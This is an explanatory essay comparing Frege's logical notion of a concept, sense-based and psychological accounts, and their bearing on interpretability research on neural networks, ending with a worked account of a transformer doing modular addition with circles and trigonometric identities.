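# Fregean and psychological concepts, and whether AI systems have concepts

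## What Frege and psychologists mean by a concept

Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) was a German mathematician and philosopher, and a founder of modern logic. In his 1892 essay *On Concept and Object*, he remarked that people use the word "concept" sometimes in a psychological way, sometimes in a logical way, and sometimes perhaps in "a confused mixture of both". He kept to the logical use in his own work, but treated the question of which use was better as minor, so long as writers kept to the one they chose.

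Both uses are still current, and philosophers have added a third. Frege's logical concept is a kind of mathematical function. For many philosophers of language, a concept is the meaning of a word, an abstract thing that any number of people can grasp. For most psychologists, it is something inside a person's head. The difference now matters for research on artificial intelligence too. People who study the insides of AI systems often report that a system "represents the concept" of a bridge or a disease, and whether such a report is true can depend on which of these three things "concept" means.

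### Concepts as functions

Frege set out his account in *Function and Concept*, a lecture he gave in Jena in January 1891. He starts with an expression from school mathematics, 2x³ + x, which gives 3 when x is 1, 18 when x is 2, and 132 when x is 4. The number put in for x is the argument, and the result is the value. Frege argued that the function is what stays the same in 2·1³ + 1, 2·2³ + 2 and 2·4³ + 4 as the argument changes. He showed this by writing 2·( )³ + ( ), with gaps where the argument goes. He distinguished the function from the numbers and from the written formula, since a formula is only a sign, and two different signs ("1 + 1" and "6 ÷ 3") can stand for the same thing.

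He then allowed the equals sign into functions. When x is 2, "x² = 1" becomes "2² = 1", which is false, and Frege took the function's value to be falsity itself, an object he called the False. When x is 1, the value is the True. These two objects are the truth-values, and Frege defined a concept as "a function whose value is always a truth-value". An object falls under a concept when the function's value for that object is the True, so only 1 and −1 fall under the concept *square root of 1*. This report calls this the function reading of "concept".

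Frege's definition of a concept also covers functions whose arguments are not numbers. He splits the sentence "Caesar conquered Gaul" into the name "Caesar" and the remainder "( ) conquered Gaul". The remainder stands for a function whose value is True for Caesar and False for most other people. "The capital of" also stands for a function, whose value for the German Empire is Berlin, but this function is not a concept because its value is a city, not a truth-value. A function that takes two arguments and always yields a truth-value, such as the one "( ) > ( )" stands for, is a relation.

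The example that matters most for what follows is a second equation, (x + 1)² = 2(x + 1). Here are both equations for the four arguments that Frege tried on the simpler one:

| x | x² = 1 | (x + 1)² | 2(x + 1) | (x + 1)² = 2(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | true | 0 | 0 | true |
| 0 | false | 1 | 2 | false |
| 1 | true | 4 | 4 | true |
| 2 | false | 9 | 6 | false |

The two equations also agree for every other number. Multiplying out the second equation gives x² + 2x + 1 = 2x + 2, and subtracting 2x + 1 from both sides leaves x² = 1. Each step is reversible, so the two equations are true of exactly the same numbers. But the first describes a square root of 1, while the second describes, as Frege put it, a number less by 1 than a number whose square equals its double. A person could fully understand both descriptions without knowing that they fit the same two numbers.

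A concept's extension consists of the things it is true of, which here are 1 and −1 under both descriptions. Functions in Frege's sense differ only in which value they give for each argument, so on the function reading there is no difference between the two descriptions. Frege's *Comments on "Über Sinn und Bedeutung"*, notes from the early 1890s, makes the general point that, as far as the laws of logic are concerned, concepts differ only insofar as their extensions do. Strictly speaking, he would not have called the two concepts identical, though this does not affect the example. *Some Fregean Considerations on Predicates and Their Reference* collects the passages in which he reserved identity for objects and allowed concepts only a corresponding relation, which holds whenever their extensions coincide.

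Philosophers have a standard example of the same thing from outside mathematics. Suppose that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension, and on the function reading they stand for one concept. This is harder to accept than the case of the equations. A child may know that frogs have hearts without ever having heard of kidneys. And while algebra guarantees that the two equations agree, hearts and kidneys go together only because of how animals happened to evolve. This difference doesn't matter on the function reading either, because functions with the same values count as the same function, whatever the reason their values match.

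Frege also required that, for every object, it be settled whether the object falls under a given concept. Otherwise, he thought, nobody could state logical laws about concepts. If x + 1 = 10 is to define a concept, for example, there must be a rule for what "x + 1" stands for even when x is the Sun. He thought the choice of rule was fairly unimportant, as long as there was one. Few ordinary words meet Frege's requirement. Words like "bald" and "striped" have borderline cases, so strictly they don't stand for Fregean concepts. Anyone who wants to apply the function reading to them has to draw a line that ordinary speakers have not drawn.

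### The concept horse, and existence

Frege called everything that is not a function an object, including people, planets, numbers, the two truth-values, and extensions. He thought the notion was too simple to define properly. The mark of an object is that an expression for it has no empty place. A concept, by contrast, is incomplete, or "unsaturated", and needs an object to complete it.

Frege conceded that "complete" and "unsaturated" were only figures of speech, but he argued that something in every statement must be incomplete. "The number 2" followed by "the concept *prime number*" is just two names in a row, which state nothing. They need a link, as in "the number 2 falls under the concept *prime number*". The words "falls under" can link them because they have a gap on each side. If we treat the link as another complete thing and name it "the relation of an object to the concept it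 falls under", we have three names in a row and still no sentence, and naming further links would only add more names.

Frege defended this position against the philosopher Benno Kerry, who denied that concepts and objects exclude each other. Kerry's example was the sentence "the concept 'horse' is a concept easily attained". He argued that its first words plainly pick out a concept, yet the sentence treats that concept as an object falling under another concept. Frege answered that "the concept *horse*" is a name, because the singular "the" signals an object and the phrase has no gap to be filled. It therefore designates an object and not a concept. He accepted the odd consequence that the concept *horse* is not a concept, although the city of Berlin is a city. He called this an awkwardness of language that he could not avoid and asked readers to allow him "a pinch of salt". We can speak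 of the concept without turning it into an object only by using the predicate, "( ) is a horse", and leaving the gap open. Philosophers still argue over whether he needed to say any of this.

Kerry's example also shows that the word "concept" can be used in two senses. A learner who easily attains the concept of a horse presumably gains the capacity to think about horses or to recognise them, which is a fact about the learner's psychology. A function from objects to truth-values is not the kind of thing a young child acquires. Frege believed that Kerry had mixed his own use of "concept" with Frege's, and in this case the complaint looks fair.

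Although a concept cannot be an object, statements can still be about it. "There is at least one square root of 4" means that the concept *square root of 4* is not empty, so it is a statement about that concept and not about 2 or −2. Frege therefore treated existence as a second-level concept, one whose arguments are themselves concepts. Given a first-level concept f, it yields the True if f is true of at least one object, and the False otherwise. His notation builds existence out of "every" and "not", so to assert that there is a square root of 1 is to deny that every argument makes "x² = 1" false. Since existence takes concepts as arguments, it cannot take objects. On this view, "there is Julius Caesar" is senseless, neither true nor false, whereas "there is a man whose name is Julius Caesar" makes sense because "man whose name is Julius Caesar" is a predicate. Frege used the distinction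 against the ontological proof of God, which in his view treats existence as a first-level concept, like any other quality a thing might have.

Frege's essay also makes a smaller distinction between what a concept requires of the things that fall under it, which he called its marks, and what is true of the concept itself. The number 2 falls under the concept *positive whole number less than 10* because it is positive, whole and less than 10. Those three conditions are marks of the concept, but the concept itself is neither positive nor less than 10.

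### Sense and reference

If logic distinguishes concepts only by their extensions, the difference any student notices between the two equations needs another explanation. Frege explains it by distinguishing sense from reference. The reference of an expression is what it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing, which later writers call a mode of presentation. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but a person who does not know this can believe that the Evening Star goes round the Sun faster than the Earth does and deny it of the Morning Star. For Frege, the sentences that say this of each star have the same reference, the True, but express different thoughts. Likewise, "2⁴ = 4²" and "4·4 = 4²" differ in sense, although 2⁴ and 4·4 are the same number.

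Frege first drew the distinction between sense and reference for names. His *Comments* extend it to predicates. A predicate has both a sense and a reference, and its reference is a concept. Frege warned that it is easy to confuse this distinction with the one between concepts and objects, and so to wrongly group concepts with senses and objects with references. Replacing a predicate with another that has the same extension changes the thought but not the truth-value. So "x² = 1" and "(x + 1)² = 2(x + 1)" have different senses, but there is no logical difference between their references.

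Later philosophers deliberately used "concept" for the sense, which Frege had warned against. The best-known case is the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Margolis and Laurence (2007) report in *The Ontology of Concepts* that Peacocke acknowledged that his concepts were not what Frege called concepts and regarded the disagreement as purely terminological. By his test, C and D are different concepts if replacing one with the other in some complete thought can turn an uninformative thought into a potentially informative one. "A number is a square root of 1 just if it is a square root of 1" is uninformative, but "A number is a square root of 1 just if it is less by 1 than a number whose square equals its double" might be informative to many people. So these are two concepts by Peacocke's test, though only one on the function reading. The same is true of having a heart and having kidneys.

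On the sense reading, a concept is a Fregean sense, which is an abstract way of presenting something and a constituent of propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence means and what two people share when both believe that grass is green. "Abstract" means that a sense has no location in space and would exist even if nobody had ever thought of it. Frege called propositions "thoughts", which can cause further confusion because he did not mean events in anybody's mind.

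The phrase "Fregean concept" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the function, which Frege himself called a concept, or the sense, which is what most philosophers who call themselves Fregeans about concepts mean. A quick way to tell which one an author means is to ask how many concepts the author would say the two equations express.

### Concepts in the head, and concepts as abilities

Psychologists generally use "concept" to mean a mental representation that is a constituent of beliefs, desires and other thoughts. Khalidi (2023), in the book chapter *Concepts*, reports that most cognitive scientists identify concepts with types of mental representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On a widespread theory of the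 mind, each of these beliefs is an internal representation with parts, such as one that stands for Dave and one for being taller. Sue can infer the third belief from the first two because the beliefs share parts, and these parts are concepts in the psychological sense. Writers often put the names of such representations in capitals, as in DAVE or CHAIR. A representation's conceptual role is the role it plays in a system's inferences and other processing.

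"Type" here contrasts with "token". If two people each say "chair", their two utterances are tokens of one type, the word "chair". Likewise, Sue's representation CHAIR and her neighbour's are two tokens that may belong to one type. When people say that the two women share a concept, a defender of the psychological reading takes "concept" to mean the type. According to Margolis and Laurence, a sense, by contrast, has no tokens, and everyone who grasps it grasps numerically the same thing. Whether this gives senses an advantage over representations is a long-running dispute.

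A representation also has a vehicle, which is the state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. The two can have different properties. The word "long" is short, and a brain state that represents a chair is made of cells and has no legs. Margolis and Laurence compare the mind to a digital computer, whose parts interact through physical causes alone but are arranged so that their interactions fit what the symbols mean. Frege drew a similar distinction in arithmetic, where some of his contemporaries wanted to treat numbers as nothing more than written numerals. The number 1 gives 1 when multiplied by itself. Frege observed that the printed figure has no such property, and that no microscope or chemical test could detect it there. Similarly, measuring a vehicle on its own can't establish what it represents. That requires looking at how the vehicle is connected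 with other things.

Another tradition, the abilities view, holds that having a concept is having certain abilities, such as sorting things and drawing inferences, rather than having an inner representation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, having the concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain conclusions about them. Many who hold this view follow Ludwig Wittgenstein in doubting that an inner representation explains anything, since one would still have to explain what gives it its meaning. Opponents answer that the abilities themselves need explaining, and that inner representations are the best available explanation. The two views can overlap. Khalidi, for example, takes concepts to be real psychological kinds but distinguishes them partly by the thinker's abilities to discriminate and infer, and partly by how the concepts came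 about.

An account of what a concept is does not settle what it is to have one. Khalidi separates several questions that researchers tend to blend, including what makes a concept the concept of apple rather than of orange, how thinkers acquire it, and what it takes to possess it. Concept possession is the relation between a thinker and a concept that the thinker can use in thought, and each account describes it differently. On the psychological reading, the thinker has a suitable representation available. On the abilities view, possession depends on what the thinker can do, and on the sense reading, the thinker has to "grasp" the sense, whatever that involves. The function reading doesn't include a relation to a thinker, because a function from objects to truth-values pairs things with the True and the False whether or not anyone is thinking. The nearest thing to possessing such a function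 would be a process that computes it, or that gets its values right often enough. A coin-sorting machine does that for "is a ten-pence piece", but few people would say the machine has a concept in the psychologist's sense.

### What goes on in a neural network

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which calculate in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to stored settings called weights, applies a simple rule to the results, and passes a new list to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than engineers writing them by hand. It adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs are good, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. The research field that tries to find out is called interpretability.

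An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at some layer for a given input. A large language model, which is a network trained to continue text, computes a list for every piece of text at every layer, and each list may contain thousands of numbers. Psychologists say that a concept is "activated" when a person brings it to mind, but an activation in a network need not involve bringing a concept to mind. Engineers call the pieces of text "tokens", which has little to do with philosophers' distinction between tokens and types.

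A list of numbers marks a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and a thousand numbers fix one in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow, and we can measure how far an activation lies along it. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Much interpretability research rests on the working assumption that directions like this, and not only the separate numbers in the list, correspond to things people would recognise.

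A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about language, the researcher runs many French and English sentences through the network, records the activations, and searches for a direction along which the French ones score high and the English ones low. With a cut-off added, the probe gives a yes or no for any activation, so it computes a concept in Frege's sense. The objects that fall under this concept are activations, and French sentences are related to it only through the activations they produce in the network. A successful probe does not show that the network itself uses the information the probe reads.

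A feature is a unit (one position in the list) or a direction that researchers treat as standing for one thing. They usually name it by looking at the inputs on which it scores highest and asking what these have in common. If two descriptions fit exactly the same inputs, this evidence cannot favour one over the other, which is the same problem that arose with hearts and kidneys.

Steering can show that a direction affects a network's output, which a probe alone cannot establish. The researcher changes an activation along a chosen direction while the network is running and observes the output. Adding two units of the direction above to (3, 4) gives (4.2, 5.6), and the calculation continues from the altered numbers. If steering makes a language model switch from English to French, the direction affects what the model writes. However, a large enough change can move activations outside the range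 that ordinary inputs produce, and a direction that changes the output there may play a different part, or none, when the network runs undisturbed.

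## Two names for one writer: are concepts abstract senses or mental representations?

George Orwell's real name was Eric Blair. Someone who has read *1984* but knows nothing about its author's life may well accept "George Orwell wrote *1984*" and reject "Eric Blair wrote *1984*". Both sentences are about the same man and the same book, so they are true or false together. The reader is ill-informed but not irrational, because you can't tell from the sentence about Orwell that Blair wrote the book. So what people think depends on more than which things they are thinking about. Philosophers call the task of explaining what else it depends on the mode-of-presentation problem. The sense reading and the psychological reading offer rival solutions to it.

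Peacocke's test, which separated the two equations in the previous section, also separates the two names. "George Orwell is George Orwell" is uninformative, while "George Orwell is Eric Blair" may be informative. These thoughts differ only in that the second has BLAIR where the first repeats ORWELL, so ORWELL and BLAIR are two concepts. The test requires only that the thought be potentially informative, so a biographer who has known for decades that Orwell was Blair still has both concepts.

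Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, argues that the real difficulty is explaining what people do and feel, not how we talk about belief. Suppose Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books but isn't much affected. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is very upset, because Sam was an eccentric neighbour he was fond of. Fred doesn't know that Clemens was Twain. If the content of a belief depended only on whom it is about and what it attributes to him, Fred would already have believed that Clemens had died when he read the newspaper. His beliefs then couldn't explain why he grieved only after the grocer spoke to him.

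Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to develop the psychological reading, once proposed treating such cases as rare exceptions to the laws of psychology. Heck replies that they are not rare. Heck once looked out of a study window, saw a cat that resembled Joe, an indoor cat, and realised only after a minute or two that it was Joe. Until then, Heck was thinking about one cat in two ways. The same thing happens whenever people are slow to recognise something. Fodor later gave up the proposal.

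### What each side can explain

The best argument for mental representations is based on the productivity of thought, which is people's capacity to think an enormous number of different thoughts. Margolis and Laurence illustrate it with a calculation by the psychologist George Miller. Suppose that a speaker building a 20-word sentence has on average ten words to choose from at each step. That gives 10²⁰ possible sentences, all of which we could understand. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. There are therefore about a billion of these sentences for every neuron, and someone who had read one per second since the Big Bang would have read about 0.1% of them.

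The figure is rough, and some of these sentences may express the same thought, as "the dog bit Tim" and "Tim was bitten by the dog" arguably do. But no brain could store so many thoughts ready-made. On the psychological reading, a thinker instead has a limited stock of representations and rules for combining them, and can apply the rules again to the results. The claim that thought has no upper limit is more contentious, because it holds only if we ignore the limits of memory and attention. For this reason, Fodor came to rely less on productivity and more on the claim that anyone able to think one thought can also think others related to it in meaning.

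Another argument concerns how reasons can also be causes. Sue reaches for a glass because she wants wine and believes that the glass contains wine. Her desire and belief make the action reasonable, but they must also cause her arm to move, which is a physical event. The comparison with a computer suggests how they could do both. If the representation WINE occurs in both her desire and her belief, a mechanism sensitive only to the physical form of representations can combine the two and produce the right movement.

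Defenders of senses start instead from the claim that two people with the same belief share a proposition. If concepts are parts of propositions, people can share concepts too. Senses also account for empty names. "Pegasus" refers to nothing, yet people understand it, so understanding a name can't always consist in knowing what it refers to. Finally, senses explain the case of Orwell and Blair, because the two names present one man in two ways, and a reader can grasp both senses without learning that they present the same person.

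So one side has mainly tried to explain how people think, and the other the content of their thoughts. Philosophers on each side have argued that what the other side calls concepts cannot be concepts, even though the two tasks look compatible.

### Can two people share a representation?

Frege objected to mental representations because people cannot share them. His word *Vorstellung*, usually translated as "idea", covered sensations as well as mental images, each of which belongs to one person, as a pain does. He wrote that two people can grasp the same sense but cannot have the same idea. Concepts need to be shareable, since historians ask whether the ancient Greeks had our concept of happiness, and even Fodor treated it as non-negotiable that many people can have the same concept.

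Margolis and Laurence reply that Frege's argument confuses types with tokens. By the same reasoning, two people could never utter the same sentence, because each makes a separate noise. Peacocke argues that there are concepts nobody will ever acquire, and Margolis and Laurence answer that these are types without tokens.

Glock (2009), in *Concepts: Where Subjectivism Goes Wrong*, argues that distinguishing types of mental representation from their tokens gives Frege what he wanted. Types are abstract and have no location or effects, which is what Frege said of whatever thinkers share. Tokens have locations and effects, but nobody shares them. Glock compares this to two women who live far apart and "ride the same bicycle" in the sense that they ride the same model. He concludes that anyone who calls concepts both shareable and located in the head is using "concept" first for the type and then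 for the token.

Glock is right about this, and some of Fodor's statements need a small correction. Defenders of the psychological reading can say that a concept is a type of mental representation and that its tokens have the causal effects. Such a type is abstract, but it isn't a Fregean sense, because a sense has no tokens in anybody's head. Glock also maintains that concepts are something signs represent, not signs themselves, whether types or tokens. The point about sharing doesn't establish this much stronger claim.

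Frege also worried that even if two people's ideas were alike, nobody could put them side by side in one mind and check. Michael Dummett, a leading interpreter of Frege, turned this into an argument about language: if words got their meanings from private representations, communication would rest on faith. Margolis and Laurence respond that communication requires people to attach matching representations to their words, but does not require them to prove that the representations match. Learning a language normally ensures the match, and when it does not, people misunderstand each other, as sometimes happens. Although Glock defends Frege, he calls the claim that nobody can compare ideas "highly problematic" and does not rely on it.

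Another objection is that representations and concepts don't correspond one to one. The American philosopher Georges Rey observed that the same mental image of Paris could accompany thoughts of Paris and thoughts of France. Peacocke made the converse point that different people might represent the same concept differently. The reply is that we can sort tokens into types in more than one way. If we sort words by spelling, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money belong together, while the English "cat" and the French "chat" do not. Sorting by meaning reverses both results. We can also sort representations either by what they are like or by what they mean, and sorting them by meaning removes both mismatches.

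### Does an inner representation explain anything?

Margolis and Laurence also answer critics who appeal to minds without structured representations or to the minds of Martians. The most influential objection to representations, though, is that they lead to a regress. Suppose someone explains the meaning of the word "dog" by its link to the inner representation DOG. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn called such theories "dog-legged" and complained that they make no progress, because we then need to know what gives DOG its meaning. If the answer is another representation, the question comes up again, and if it is something else, we could have used it to explain the word directly. Dummett argued similarly that when a word brings an image to mind, we still have to ask what makes the image stand for anything.

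Part of the answer is that an explanation of meaning may work for inner representations even though it fails for words. Some theories say that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it to occur. This fails for English, because people who see a bird seldom say "that's a bird". But seeing a bird may well cause them to think THAT'S A BIRD. If such a theory were correct, no further layer would be needed to explain what the inner representation means.

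The regress argument also depends on there being no other reason to believe in representations. Productivity, the rational order of thought, and the patterns of error and breakdown that psychologists record all provide reasons that have nothing to do with the meanings of words. Once we have representations for those purposes, we can use them to explain language too, which answers the charge that they are idle. This doesn't explain what gives DOG its meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on a theory that does.

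### The Mixed View, and what it is to grasp a sense

If we can sort representations by meaning, and meanings are senses, then the two accounts are compatible. Margolis and Laurence call the combination the Mixed View. On this view, concepts are mental representations, and two representations belong to the same type when they express the same sense. Our reader of *1984* would have two representations, GEORGE ORWELL and ERIC BLAIR, which take part in inferences and affect behaviour. They count as different concepts because they express different senses.

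Margolis and Laurence consider the Mixed View coherent because the psychological reading leaves open what meanings are. Defenders of that reading hold that representations have meanings, without identifying the two, so the meanings could be senses. But Margolis and Laurence still reject the Mixed View. Representations already explain productivity and rational action in this view, so the reason to add senses would have to be that they solve the mode-of-presentation problem. They give two reasons to doubt that senses can do this.

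One objection is that nobody has explained what it is to grasp a sense. "Grasp" is a metaphor. We can grasp a cup because it acts on our hands and eyes, but a sense is abstract and acts on nothing. If the relation between a thinker and a sense isn't causal, it is hard to say what it is. Our knowledge of numbers raises similar puzzles, but Margolis and Laurence set aside general doubts about abstract objects. They object more narrowly that Fred's grief is a psychological change, and anyone who explains it by his relation to a sense needs to say how that relation makes a difference to him.

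The other reason comes from Fodor. We can think of the number two as the only even prime, as the sum of one and one, or as Tim's favourite number. Senses exist outside our minds just as numbers do, so it seems we could also think of a single sense in several ways. Someone might then grasp one sense of "Orwell" twice without noticing that it was the same sense, and the problem that senses were meant to solve would arise again for senses themselves. Frege needs modes of presentation that can each be grasped in only one way, or that have only one "handle", as Fodor put it, and he can't simply stipulate that senses are like this.

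Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review essay on Fodor's book *Concepts*, had already defended Frege. They imagine Juan, a fervent Uruguayan nationalist who thinks in both English and Spanish. When he thinks of Cicero in Spanish, as "Cicerón", he is slightly more inclined to conclude that Latin philosophers were gifted. The two names have the same sense, yet they affect his thinking differently. Fodor would call this one sense with two ways of thinking attached to it. Stainton and Viger agree, but deny that this is a problem for Frege. He attributed some psychological differences to the "tone" or "colouring" of words, which he regarded as mental, and never claimed that every such difference is a difference in sense.

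That seems a fair answer about Juan, who knows that Cicerón is Cicero. But if he didn't know, "Cicero is Cicerón" would be news to him, and by Peacocke's test there would be two senses where there had seemed to be one. The test therefore rules out a single sense that a thinker could grasp in two ways without connecting them. This is a reasonable rule for counting senses, but it doesn't explain how Juan's mind keeps the two senses apart, which is the kind of explanation Fodor was asking for.

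Stainton and Viger also reject Fodor's comparison with numbers. For Frege, we get at a number by grasping the sense of a numeral. If a sense were another object like a number, we would need a further sense to get at it, and so on without end. Following Dummett, they suggest that to grasp a sense is to understand an expression, which is to be able to use it correctly in a language. This brings the sense reading close to the abilities view and replaces the metaphor of grasping with something we can investigate, but it ties grasping to language. Margolis and Laurence cite a large body of research on thinking in infants, animals and adults who have lost most of their language, none of whom could grasp senses in this way.

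Defenders of senses have continued the argument since 2007. In *Sense, Mentalese, and Ontology*, Beck (2013) replies to Margolis and Laurence. He argues that Fregeans can withstand the objection that mind-independence makes senses more suspect than symbols of "Mentalese", Fodor's name for the inner language he believed we think in. Beck also tries to clarify what senses would have to be. Dejnožka (2022), in *Twenty Fregean Ways to Quantify Over Frege's Senses*, holds that senses are neither objects nor functions, and reports that Dummett recanted his earlier view and came to agree. If they are right, Fodor's comparison fails, because numbers are objects. But their view raises a problem like the one about the concept *horse*. Frege's logic allows general statements about objects and functions, so if senses are neither, it is unclear how to use that logic even to say that there is a sense two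 people both grasp.

Not every defender can take this route. In *Fregean Senses, Modes of Presentation, and Concepts* (2001), Edward Zalta proposed a theory of abstract modes of presentation as a theory of concepts. He treats the sense of a name as an abstract individual, and was still defending that position in a 2024 seminar lecture on Fregean senses. As for how we grasp senses, Richards suggests in *Cognitive Phenomenology and Indirect Sense* that thinking something has a conscious character of its own, different from any sensation, and that this character can serve as the sense. We would then grasp senses by experiencing them. Richards holds that such a sense is the same for everyone, but Frege insisted that senses are no part of anybody's mind, and might not have counted this character as a sense. In *Is Intentionality a Relation* (2024), Bourget and Mendelovici still list as a challenge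 explaining how we entertain abstract contents and how such contents play any part in our psychology.

### Two Chomskys

If senses don't explain the difference between ORWELL and BLAIR, something about the representations themselves has to. An obvious candidate is conceptual role. Thinking of the man as ORWELL leads a person to conclusions about novels, while thinking of him as BLAIR may not. The American philosopher Ned Block gave another example. If he believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" but has forgotten who he is, he may stay where he is. Both beliefs are about the same man and the same danger, but they affect his behavior differently.

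Margolis and Laurence show that conceptual role is too coarse to capture every difference between representations of the same thing. At a party, Bob hears people discussing a famous writer called Noam Chomsky who has written a great deal about politics, and he forms a representation, CHOMSKY₁. Later he hears others discussing a famous writer called Noam Chomsky who works on linguistics and philosophy. Bob assumes that this is someone else and forms CHOMSKY₂. He has no interest in either subject and soon forgets everything except that each man is a famous writer. The two representations refer to the same man and now support the same inferences, such as that he is a writer, that he is human and that he eats. But Bob can still think that Chomsky₁ is not Chomsky₂, though he would never think that Chomsky₁ is not Chomsky₁.

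Margolis and Laurence suggest that Bob's two representations of Chomsky, CHOMSKY₁ and CHOMSKY₂, differ in something like spelling. A mind must be able to recognise when the same representation turns up again, and they call whatever properties it uses to do this "mental orthography". One could treat modes of presentation as a combination of spelling and conceptual role, but Fodor preferred spelling alone. He argued that there is no principled way to decide which inferences belong to a concept, and that if all of them do, no two people share a concept, because no two people draw exactly the same inferences.

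Spelling works well inside one head. The philosopher Murat Aydede pointed out that it does not work between heads. Suppose Anne has also forgotten everything about Chomsky except that he is a famous writer. Is her representation the same concept as Bob's CHOMSKY₁ or his CHOMSKY₂? Nothing settles this, because mental spellings are probably as arbitrary as file numbers, and it would mean nothing for one of Bob's to match Anne's. Margolis and Laurence can live with that, since intuition doesn't settle it either. They find the following variation harder to accept:

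| Representation | Refers to | Linked to the name | Conceptual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's first | Orwell | "George Orwell" | R1 |
| Bob's second | Orwell | "Eric Blair" | R2 |
| Anne's | Orwell | "George Orwell" | R1 |

Anyone would match Anne's representation with the first of Bob's two. But Fodor allows only reference and spelling to decide whether representations match. All three have the same reference, and spellings can't be compared between people, so he has no grounds for matching Anne's representation with one of Bob's rather than the other.

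Margolis and Laurence advise him to bring conceptual role back without making it part of what a concept is. Bob's first representation and Anne's have the same role, so they affect Bob's and Anne's thinking in much the same way. We can use this fact in explanations whether or not we count the two representations as the same concept. Margolis and Laurence regard that choice as "little more than a bookkeeping issue".

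This is sensible advice, but it weakens their answer to Frege, which was that two people share a concept when they have tokens of the same type. If we distinguish types partly by spelling, there may be no fact about whether Bob's token and Anne's belong to the same type, only facts about how similar their roles are. Similar roles are probably enough for most psychological purposes. Someone who wants different people to have strictly the same concept still has a reason to believe in senses, provided someone can explain what grasping them involves.

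Another possibility, which Heck explores, is that Fred has two beliefs with the same content. Fred surely acquires a new belief when he talks to the grocer, but it doesn't follow, without further argument, that the belief has a new *content*. If the content is the same, the news that Twain was Clemens would connect the two beliefs without revealing any difference in what they represent. The standard worry is that something other than content would then explain Fred's grief, so the explanation would no longer be about what he believes. Heck argues that this worry rests on an illusion, and that psychologists could still explain people's behaviour by the contents of their beliefs.

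### Is the dispute only about a word?

Perhaps everyone could agree to use different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers calling mental representations "concepts₁", abilities "concepts₂" and senses "concepts₃". This resolves one disagreement, between Peacocke and Frege, because they applied "concept" to different things and neither had to deny that the other's things exist.

Separating the meanings of "concept" with subscripts works less well for the dispute between senses and representations, because any disagreement can be treated this way. We could write "human₁" for humans with primate ancestors and "human₂" for humans without them, and say that biologists and creationists are merely talking about different things. We would still have to find out which kind of human exists. Likewise, someone who adopts "concept₁" and "concept₃" still has to ask whether thinking uses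 inner parts that recur from one thought to the next, as Fodor insisted and Dummett doubted, and whether there are any senses for us to grasp. Glock, who sides with Frege on how people share concepts, also thinks it "too sanguine" to suppose that the two camps merely have different interests.

Some of the dispute does disappear when we rename things. Whether Bob's conceptual role is part of his concept or only accompanies it makes no difference to anything Bob will think or do. The subscripts also make it easier to check what a claim implies. "Bob and Anne have the same concept₃" means that they grasp the same sense, and evidence for it would include which statements could be news to them. "Bob and Anne have the same concept₁" means that they have representations of the same type, and supporting it would require knowing something about what goes on inside them.

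## Two networks that add: the same function computed in different ways

Researchers can inspect every number in a small neural network, which they can't do with Bob's representations of Chomsky. Some of the networks they have studied most closely do modular addition, which is how hours add up on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37.

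In Frege's terms, "a + b = c modulo 113" stands for a relation with three arguments. Its value is the True for 100, 50 and 37, and the False for 100, 50 and 38. It is true of 12,769 of the 1,442,897 possible triples, one for each choice of a and b. A network trained to do this addition receives a and b, calculates a score for every possible c, and answers with the c that scores highest. If we count a triple as true whenever c is the network's answer for a and b, a network that makes no mistakes computes exactly this relation.

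### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 70%, as we would expect if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

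They found that the network places the numbers on circles. On the simplest circle, neighbouring numbers are 360/113 degrees (about 3.19°) apart, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9°, the position of 37.

The network has no list of angles to add, however. It stores the position of each number as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

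cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100, the cosine is 0.75 and the sine is −0.66. For 50, they are −0.94 and 0.35. The identities give −0.47 and 0.88, which are the cosine and sine of 117.9°. To score a candidate c, the network in effect subtracts the angle of c from 117.9° and takes the cosine of the difference. This is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

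With only this circle, 38 would score 0.998, too close to 37's score of 1. The network therefore uses five other circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart. On these circles, 38 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the circles count equally, 37 totals 5 and 38 totals about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, the network's performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it improved slightly. So the network's answers depend on these circles, which a probe alone could not have shown.

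### The Clock and the Pizza

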